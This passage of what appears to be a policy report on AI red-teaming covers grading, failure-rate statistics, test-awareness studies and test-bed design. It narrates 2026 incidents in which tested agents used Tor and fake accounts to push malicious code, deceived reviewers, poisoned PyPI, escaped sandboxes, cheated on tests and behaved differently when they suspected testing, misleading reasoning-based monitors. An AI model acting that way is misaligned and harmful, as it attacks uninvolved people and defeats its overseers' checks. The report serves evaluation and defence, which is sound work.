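All of those measures depend on grading, but the challenge specifies little about it. A project on grading would have to publish large sets of outputs labelled by several qualified people, including the cases where they disagreed. It would also have to report each grader's misses and false alarms for each model, and add new outputs as models change. This need not be expensive. At three minutes per output, one reviewer could label 2,000 outputs in 100 hours, and having three reviewers label them all would take 300 hours in total.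 Specialists in weapons or rare languages would cost more, but still far less than a laboratory trial.

Such a project should also publish the individual attempts behind every success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless the original team kept detailed records. With the full records, another team could rescore the results using a different definition of harm, a better grader or fewer attempts, without repeating the attacks. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, a funder could give approved researchers access.

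The remaining steps need a separate experiment. A funder could send the same 100 findings to several independent teams and ask each to reproduce them, remove duplicates, rate their severity and check whether supposed fixes work. The funder would deliberately include some false findings and some fixes that don't work. If the teams reached very different verdicts, certification officials would have little reason to rely on any one team's verdict.

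## Do test results predict how a system behaves in use?

Even if the furniture retailer's testers grade and repeat every attempt correctly, the assistant may behave differently with customers. Customers will send far more requests than the testers did, and the assistant will be working with live tools and real data. The model may also have detected the test and changed its behaviour in response. Running more tests reduces only the difference in scale. Even a very large test can mislead if the setting differs from real use or the model detects that it is being tested.

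### Scale

Suppose the testers make 3,000 independent attempts and the assistant never fails. The usual upper limit on its true failure rate, *p*, is the rate at which a clean run of *n* attempts would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

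*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system shows no failures in n attempts, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Kaur credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this bound. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the limit is 0.1 per cent, so a service that handles 10 million similar requests a day could fail up to 10,000 times a day, or not at all. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million attempts without a failure.

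The rule also applies only if the attempts are independent and resemble real requests. Testers learn much less from 3,000 rewordings of the same ten requests than from 3,000 separate requests.

The number of tries per request matters too, because a model's answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful one. After 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 per cent had produced at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 per cent but reached only 63.9 per cent, so two models that looked equally safe after one answer differed by about ten percentage points after 10,000. Some of the late failures could be false alarms by the grader, which add up over so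 many answers.

Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They altered a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of (probability of the answer from the real model / probability from the unsafe version), counting harmless answers as zero.

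Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of it and weighting the results. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a larger saving on one small model by blending it with a less safe variant. Both methods need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can use them only on open models. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

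### Forecasting rare failures from the worst results

Testers can also study how the worst results get worse as a test grows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually fails to. In their experiments, the probability for the worst request among *n* roughly followed a power law:

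−ln *p*(*n*) ≈ *C* / *n*^*b*,

where *C* and *b* are constants. Taking logarithms again turns this curve into a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten worst requests in a test and extend it to larger numbers.

Suppose testers try 1,000 requests. The worst one produces dangerous instructions one time in 100 (10^−2). The tenth worst, which stands in for the worst of a typical 100 requests, does so one time in 1,000 (10^−3). Going from 100 requests to 1,000 therefore cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, to 1.33 at 10,000 requests and 0.89 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would produce dangerous instructions about 13 per cent of the time (10^−0.89), although no request in the test did so more than 1 per cent of the time.

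Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether to keep testing, but too rough to support a promise about daily failures. Their experiments extended forecasts at most a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 test requests to 10 million a day would mean extrapolating ten times further.

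*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast usually overstates risk, which is the safer mistake, but can understate it if the test sample misses a rare group of requests that often cause failures. If one request in 50,000 belongs to such a group, a test of 1,000 requests has a 98 per cent chance of including none of them. The ten worst results would then all come from ordinary requests, and the line drawn through them would not account for the rare group.

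Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests after release come from the same mix as those in the test. This assumption fails when an attacker learns from each refusal or customers find a new use for the product.

### Setting

Model-level testing sends text to a model and grades its reply. System-level testing covers the whole product, including its tools, the data it reads, the filters around it and the people who use it. A model-level test cannot reveal a failure that depends on one of these other parts.

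In ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI's researchers call "calculator hacking". A tester who gave the model sums without a browser would not have seen this.

Even a test that includes a browser may not predict how a system behaves in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. From these replies they forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error for any type of misbehaviour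 would have been about 2.5-fold.

Agents make the setting harder to reproduce. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which change files or depend on earlier changes. An unreleased model with live tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. For tests based on its own employees' coding sessions, OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the second model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a record of past tool responses and read-only network access, the error rate was 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

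A test can also be harsher than real use. For the test that led to its July 2026 incident, UK AISI had switched off filters that the public would normally face. Whether filters should be on depends on what the testers want to know, but a failure rate measured without them is a poor predictor of how often a filtered product will fail.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can bias results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains that a model may misbehave more if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, and less if it suspects that someone is testing its alignment.

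*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of LASR Labs and UK AISI, measured how well models can recognise tests. The researchers showed 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, to 12 models and asked each model which ones came from tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer did better than its predecessors.

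Williams and colleagues found a much sharper difference with GPT-5.2. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would look almost perfect in tests like these but would not suspect a test in about 95 per cent of real conversations. When the researchers instead had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, it labelled the resulting transcripts as tests about as often as it did real conversations.

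Both studies asked the models directly, which shows what they can recognise but not what they notice unprompted. Developers often count how many times a model mentions being tested in its reasoning. Reflection uses this count in the *Beam Model Technical Report* to compare its safety tests with real traffic, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gives a reason to take that warning seriously. The researchers studied six open models and found, in the internal calculations of each, a pattern that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the pattern barely predicted which answers contained one. The two common ways of measuring awareness, examining a model's internal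 calculations and reading its answers, can therefore give different results for the same prompt. The pattern might partly reflect the style of test questions, so it doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested.

### Does recognising a test change what models do?

The simplest way to study how testing affects a model's behavior is to tell the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the experiment with a sentence announcing a test at the start of each prompt. The bias fell sharply in almost all the models. The prompts were otherwise identical, so the announcement must have caused the change, though a model may react differently when it works out for itself that it is being tested.

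Other researchers use a technique called steering, which alters a model's internal calculations to make it more or less suspicious that it is being tested. A November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes tests in which Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

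The direction of the effect can vary by model. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, researchers asked open models to carry out harmful tasks while steering them towards or away from awareness of being tested. In realistic scenarios, Qwen3 complied 20.1 per cent of the time normally and 41.8 per cent when steered away from awareness, so its ordinary test result understated the risk. QwQ complied more when steered towards awareness, with its rate rising from 36.2 to 56.3 per cent.

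The kind of test a model perceives may explain some of these differences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it interpreted one as a test of its limits. Part of this gap may come from the requests themselves, because an obviously dangerous request is more likely both to look like a safety test and to be refused. Even so, a single figure for "awareness" could combine two opposite effects on compliance.

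Making tests more realistic can also reduce measured misbehaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. Fewer nudges would probably have reduced sabotage even without the added realism, so this is weak evidence about the effect of agents' awareness of being tested. It does suggest that some alarming results occur because the tests are artificial.

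No simple correction exists. Removing every mention of a test from a model's reasoning may leave its behaviour unchanged. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. After they removed mentions of tests from the models' reasoning, the difference was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

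Making test software more realistic only partly prevents models from recognising tests. UK AISI improved its simulated coding environment until models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks in it from real use. When asked, the models could still identify alignment tests from the tasks themselves. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Test writers therefore need tasks that a real user might set, which may be difficult for the most extreme harms.

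Some test results have already become unusable. Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It said the model's responses had often mentioned being in a test, so it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on another leading model's alignment for the same reason.

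### Comparing forecasts with what happened after release

In its first guide to AI Forge, DARPA wrote that the results of static benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance". Very few studies have checked. Williams and colleagues did, by measuring the same behaviour before and after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

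OpenAI's older safety tests reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, much as a red team reuses its old findings. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, these tests correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Tests that continued ordinary conversations predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time on the same categories. The older tests may still be good at finding failures, even though they were poor at predicting changes in how often those failures occur.

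The new method's forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. Across 60 comparisons, their correlation with the rates after release was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast could achieve a high correlation because some types of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better on the categories that changed most, which developers most need to know about.

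The researchers all work for OpenAI. They used the same automated graders before and after release, so an error the graders made both times would not show up as a bad forecast. A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Testers without access to a developer's records can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time. They were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's private data. A newer public collection that included tool use might give these testers better forecasts, and funding one looks like a good use of a modest grant.

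None of this shows whether red-team findings predict incidents. The study tracked how often models misbehaved in ordinary conversations, but did not record whether anyone was harmed or whether a red team had already found the same problem. Developers sometimes revise their assessments after something goes wrong. In 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. But nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of red-team findings before release with incidents afterwards.

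A study could answer this question for common failures. Before each release, several developers would give an independent body all their red-team findings, with a forecast of how often each problem would occur in the first three months. After release, reviewers who had not seen the forecasts would examine a random sample of conversations and collect incident reports from users and outside researchers. They would calculate what share of the findings occurred in use and what share of the incidents a red team had anticipated. A team that reported only obvious problems could do well on the first measure but would do badly on the second.

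Repairs complicate the comparison, because a problem that a developer has fixed should not turn up in use. For serious problems, developers would make the repair and forecast how often the problem would still occur. For minor ones, they could delay a randomly chosen half of the repairs by a few weeks, which would also show how well the repairs work.

The study would not need to be very large. Suppose 40 per cent of the findings that testers expected to matter turned up in use, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 80 findings of each kind, or 160 in total, which could come from eight releases with 20 findings each. In practice it would need more, since findings from the same release are likely to resemble each other. This approach would not work for catastrophic failures, because the harm would already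 have happened by the time there were enough cases to analyse.

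## What does a red-teaming test bed consist of?

A test bed for an AI agent should resemble the setting where people will use the agent, because otherwise the results may not apply there. It should also prevent the agent from doing damage outside the test bed. These aims conflict. In July 2026, for example, agents that UK AISI was testing used a realistic feature of the test bed, an open internet connection, to attack people uninvolved in the test.

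### A shopping assistant on the test bed

Suppose the furniture retailer wants to know whether its repaired assistant still refunds a two-year-old sofa when a customer's email contains a hidden instruction. Testers can look for the failure with just an account that lets them send emails and read the replies. To learn whether the model or a filter stopped an attack, they must also be able to switch the filter off. The retailer has to keep the tested version unchanged for as long as anyone may want to repeat the result.

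Outsiders who test a leading developer's models depend on the developer for all of this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on goodwill. Access can also come too late. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, and is trying to become such an evaluator.

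The assistant also needs something to act on. The testers could build a working copy of the order system and the mail server, or have another AI model make up the tools' responses. A working copy is consistent, so a refund issued at step 3 still appears in the accounts at step 40, but it takes longer to build. A model can quickly imitate almost any tool, but its responses may contradict each other. With either method, the testers must be able to restore the starting state, because a refund from one attempt would otherwise affect the next.

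A library of scenarios specifies what happens in this environment. The sofa scenario contains an order dated two years ago, an email with the hidden instruction and the assistant's normal duties, and it defines failure as a refund recorded against that order. Someone should also confirm that the assistant can finish its legitimate task without breaking a rule. Otherwise, the test may measure how the assistant reacts to an impossible job.

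Testing software loads the scenario, delivers the email, passes the assistant's commands to the simulated tools and stops the run at a set limit. The grader then checks the order system for a refund. Throughout the test, the test bed logs every message, command and network connection. An agent that works for hours can produce a log too long for anyone to read in full. In autumn 2026 UK AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

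The computing for this test would be cheap. If the retailer tried 200 emails 20 times each, and each run used 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the test would use 200 million tokens and cost $1,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. An agent trying to break into a simulated network might use 100 million tokens in one run, so 122 runs would cost $61,000 at the same price. A lower cap on computing would save money but change the result. UK AISI found that raising the cap changed both the capability it measured and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. It has also released a tool, optstop, that ends testing where the estimates are precise enough.

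The shopping assistant is easy to isolate because it doesn't need access to anything outside the test bed. The mail server can refuse to deliver messages to outside addresses. The test bed still needs rules on who may see the logs, because the logs of a successful run contain a working attack. When UK AISI and Anthropic investigated the July incident together, a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, and a larger group had versions with sensitive details removed.

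### What happened at UK AISI in July 2026

Isolation is much harder when the agent's task is to hack. UK AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. To compare a new range with an existing one, it ran seven models a total of 122 times in late July, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in the network, an exercise known as capture the flag.

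Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. But UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers gave the agents open internet access to let them download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. The testers also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Both choices were common in tests of maximum capability.

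In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes that run. After failing through the permitted routes, Mythos 5 concluded that the target system fetched software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked for a project it could use to get malicious code into the system. It chose one whose maintainer had no connection with the test. It used the anonymity network Tor to get round GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted its code. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 posted reassurances from a fake account, called the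 problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried again. The project never accepted the code, and the model was still pressing for approval when it used up its token allowance.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself, so UK AISI's security staff noticed the activity only because general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. They then stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

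Open internet access also meant that the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. Statistical formulas that assume independence would therefore overstate how much can be learned from the 122 runs. Restoring the simulated network between runs cannot prevent this if agents can store things outside it.

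Some of the scenarios were also faulty. According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions in 10 of the Mythos 5 runs put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and in seven of those the model tried to attack it anyway. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But agents also acted against outsiders in some runs with correct instructions, so the errors are only part of the explanation. The instructions did not prohibit the agents from using the internet or deceiving people.

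Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees on the main facts and counts nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum reports that, according to the assessment, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of the other eight runs. But UK AISI had written in its first account, in August, that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack its systems. Both statements could be true if the evaluation computer was inside the sandbox.

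### Replaying the attack

Complete logs let researchers test explanations for the attack by experiment. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work, because the full record becomes too long for the model to process. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, UK AISI's researchers produced such a summary of the work up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added facts to it, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the tools' responses. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

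After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. An explicit ban takes little effort to write and seems to have helped far more than evidence about the victim, but it does not replace a barrier. The original agents might have responded differently to a ban in their initial instructions.

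UK AISI's researchers interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured carrying on. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Anthropic's slightly different hypothesis of "momentum", in which the model's own notes and earlier actions imply that somebody has already approved what it is doing. The two explanations are compatible, and the replays don't distinguish between them.

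The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely did, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 stopped short, the main reason given in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, as it was for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. A test bed that made it easier to open a fake account might have produced a higher rate.

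Anthropic had already run its own simulation, a replica of an exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders during the company's testing. Its results for the newer models were much worse than UK AISI's:

| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, 100 scenarios | Anthropic: severely harmful action, replica of one exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
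| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

The two simulations used different scenarios and definitions of failure, so neither set of figures is necessarily wrong. But a buyer who saw only one column would view the newer models very differently depending on which column it was. The institutions also disagree about why those models behaved better than Mythos 5. Anthropic at least partly credits changes in training. UK AISI's researchers won't rule out evaluation awareness, because the possibility of an alignment test came up far more often in runs of the newer Anthropic models than in runs of Mythos 5, where it came up in only 2 per cent.

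### Breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI

UK AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic did so by accident. The models in Anthropic's exercises were told that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside supplier left one open. Anthropic reported three break-ins on 30 July and later found a fourth. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

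The worst case again involved Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library that most Python programmers install from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

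That last break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, and complete logs are of limited use if nobody examines them for months. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the models also had internet access. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using an automatic scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases of similar severity.

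In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should not have inferred what they believed from what they wrote. Reasoning also misled some of the new monitors Anthropic tested. Those that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led them to treat it as simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught these behaviours reliably. At UK AISI, network traffic also raised the alarm. A test bed should therefore log and check an agent's actions separately from its explanations.

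At OpenAI, the agent escaped an environment meant to contain it. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the models that broke into Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. As at UK AISI, the test omitted the usual classifiers because its purpose was to measure maximum capability.

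OpenAI then stopped running leading models on its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company restored a more limited way to run this work and assessed each job before letting it resume. In late August, many jobs were still waiting for safer environments.

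### How much realism does isolation cost?

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, after it had tightened internet controls, introduced monitoring during each run and revised how it designs tests. Internet access used to be the default for cyber testing, but staff now have to justify it for each evaluation. OpenAI has built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The Australian government's cyber security website now has guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*.

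Closing the connection removes some of what UK AISI wanted to measure, since real attackers can look things up and download new tools. A partial solution is to copy public software libraries into the test bed, so that agents can install what they need but cannot post messages, open accounts or upload code. This would probably have prevented the GitHub attack, because UK AISI had opened the connection mainly so that agents could download tools. But the copy goes out of date, and it cannot reproduce the people an attacker would try to deceive.

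A more elaborate simulation can include those people, but the agent may not treat them as real. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs on UK AISI's 100 scenarios, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for each of the other models. Astra's 32 per cent attack rate may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. If later models resemble Astra, a simulation that was good enough in 2026 may soon be useless for predicting real-world behaviour.

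A sandbox can reveal information to an agent even if the agent never escapes. UK AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The risk to outsiders seems a good enough reason to give up some realism in hacking tests. A public funder could pay for research into how much realism is lost. Researchers could take tasks that need the internet but could not plausibly harm anyone, such as installing a program and repairing it when an update breaks it, and run them on an open connection, on a copied library and in a simulation. If the simulation gave misleading results even on these tasks, there would be little reason to trust it on dangerous ones.

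### Facilities that already exist

Inspect, which UK AISI released as open-source software in 2024, is the nearest thing to a ready-made test bed for language models and agents. A tester supplies scenarios, a procedure for running the model and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs the test and keeps the logs. The institute has since added a collection of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents and a tool for analysing transcripts. In June 2026 it published more of the software it uses for its own evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its tools. Inspect doesn't provide access to unreleased models, and a hospital that used it would still have to build a convincing copy of its own records system.

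NIST's Dioptra is also free software, but it grew out of an older kind of research. It helps testers measure how far an attack, such as a doctored image or corrupted training data, reduces a model's accuracy, and it records each experiment so that others can repeat it. It suits a laboratory comparing defences for an image classifier, but it would need a lot of extra building to test an agent that sends emails and issues refunds.

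NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which began in 2024, organises tests instead of supplying software. It combines model testing, red-teaming and field tests with ordinary users, and NIST also used it for a public red-teaming exercise. One pilot scenario asked chatbots to discuss television series without revealing protected plot details. Testers could therefore study whether a system withholds protected information without having to use dangerous material. The drawback is that a model may withhold plot details more or less reliably than it withholds instructions for making a weapon.

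Some tests require access to secret, dangerous information. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, tested in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal sensitive nuclear information. The national laboratories have the specialists, cleared staff and secure computers for this work. But because their results and scenarios are classified, these facilities are of little use to hospitals or retailers.

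The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot led by NSF since January 2024, mainly addresses the shortage of computing. Researchers apply for time on government and company machines, and some companies have contributed credits for their models. In 2025 NSF began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre. The resource could provide enough computing for thousands of runs on an open model. It was not designed to contain an agent trying to escape, and after the events of 2026 it is not safe to assume that an ordinary research cluster could.

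The European Union's testing and experimentation facilities are largely physical. They opened in 2023 in four sectors (farming, health care, manufacturing and cities) so that companies could try nearly finished products under realistic conditions, for example a robot in a working field. The European Commission and national governments budgeted more than €220 million for them over five years, so the original funding runs out around the end of 2027. A red team could use such a site to find out whether misleading signs confuse a delivery robot, but the site would be little help in testing a general chatbot.

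Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs organisations that use AI with specialist testing companies. It grew out of a 2025 pilot that matched 17 organisations with 16 testers. The tests cover a complete application in the setting where it is used, but they depend on the organisation volunteering and on how much of its system it is willing to expose.

### Building a test bed and keeping it current

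Few organisations publish what their test environments cost. METR priced the two biology benchmarks at up to $2.9 million, which gives a rough idea of what it costs to write good scenarios, but neither benchmark needed a simulated network. The European facilities average about €11 million a year for each of their four fields, including physical sites that most AI red-teaming would not need.

Security may now be one of the larger costs. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams after the incidents. Assuming each engineer costs $400,000 a year, one month of their time costs $5 million, half of the maximum that Congress earmarked for the NIST centre in 2026. The engineers worked on much more than test environments, and a small test bed for shopping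 assistants would need nothing similar, but a public facility that wanted to run the most capable hacking models without their safeguards might need security work on that scale.

The environments also become less useful over time. One of UK AISI's ranges simulates a 32-step break-in at a company, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. gentic.news reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier version of the same model. Once models finish a range nearly every time, testers can no longer use it to compare them. Models also find shortcuts, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Someone has to close each shortcut and check that the intended solution still works.

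Replacing an environment carries risks too, because the new one has had less use and its faults are less likely to have been found. UK AISI now also checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. After the incident, it reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A grant that pays only for construction would not cover this work. A more realistic budget would include permanent engineers to maintain the scenarios, people to watch the riskiest runs, and money to cover a pause of several weeks in testing when something goes wrong.

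## Should test beds be shared, and who should run them?

Most organisations that would benefit from a test bed can't afford to staff and update their own, so they might share one. Sharing could also make results comparable, let universities and small firms take part, keep dangerous tests under better control and preserve a record of how AI systems fail. The evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

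### What sharing saves

Building its own test bed might cost a company $1 million. About $700,000 of that would go on isolation, logging, testing software and graders, which are much the same everywhere, and $300,000 on a copy of the company's own systems. A shared facility builds the common parts once, though perhaps for $3 million, because it has to suit many users and keep their data apart. Each user still pays $300,000 for the copy of its systems and, say, $100,000 to connect it. In millions of dollars, sharing among *n* users is cheaper when

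3 + 0.4*n* < *n*,

which requires more than five users. Twenty users would spend $11 million instead of $20 million. Real costs will differ, but sharing only pays if the users need the same parts. Two retailers with shopping assistants probably do. A retailer and a laboratory that designs proteins may not.

Free software such as Inspect already supplies many of the common parts of a test bed. A shared facility therefore has to justify its cost mainly by providing what software can't, such as secure computers, secret scenarios, specialist staff and access to unreleased models.

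Queues reduce the saving from sharing a test bed. Developers tend to want tests in the weeks before a release, and a large developer can fill a small facility by itself. The US Defense Department's National Cyber Range, where testers attack copies of military networks, drew more demand than one site could meet, and the department has since added more sites. An operator can reserve time for small users, but some of that time will go unused.

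### Comparable results

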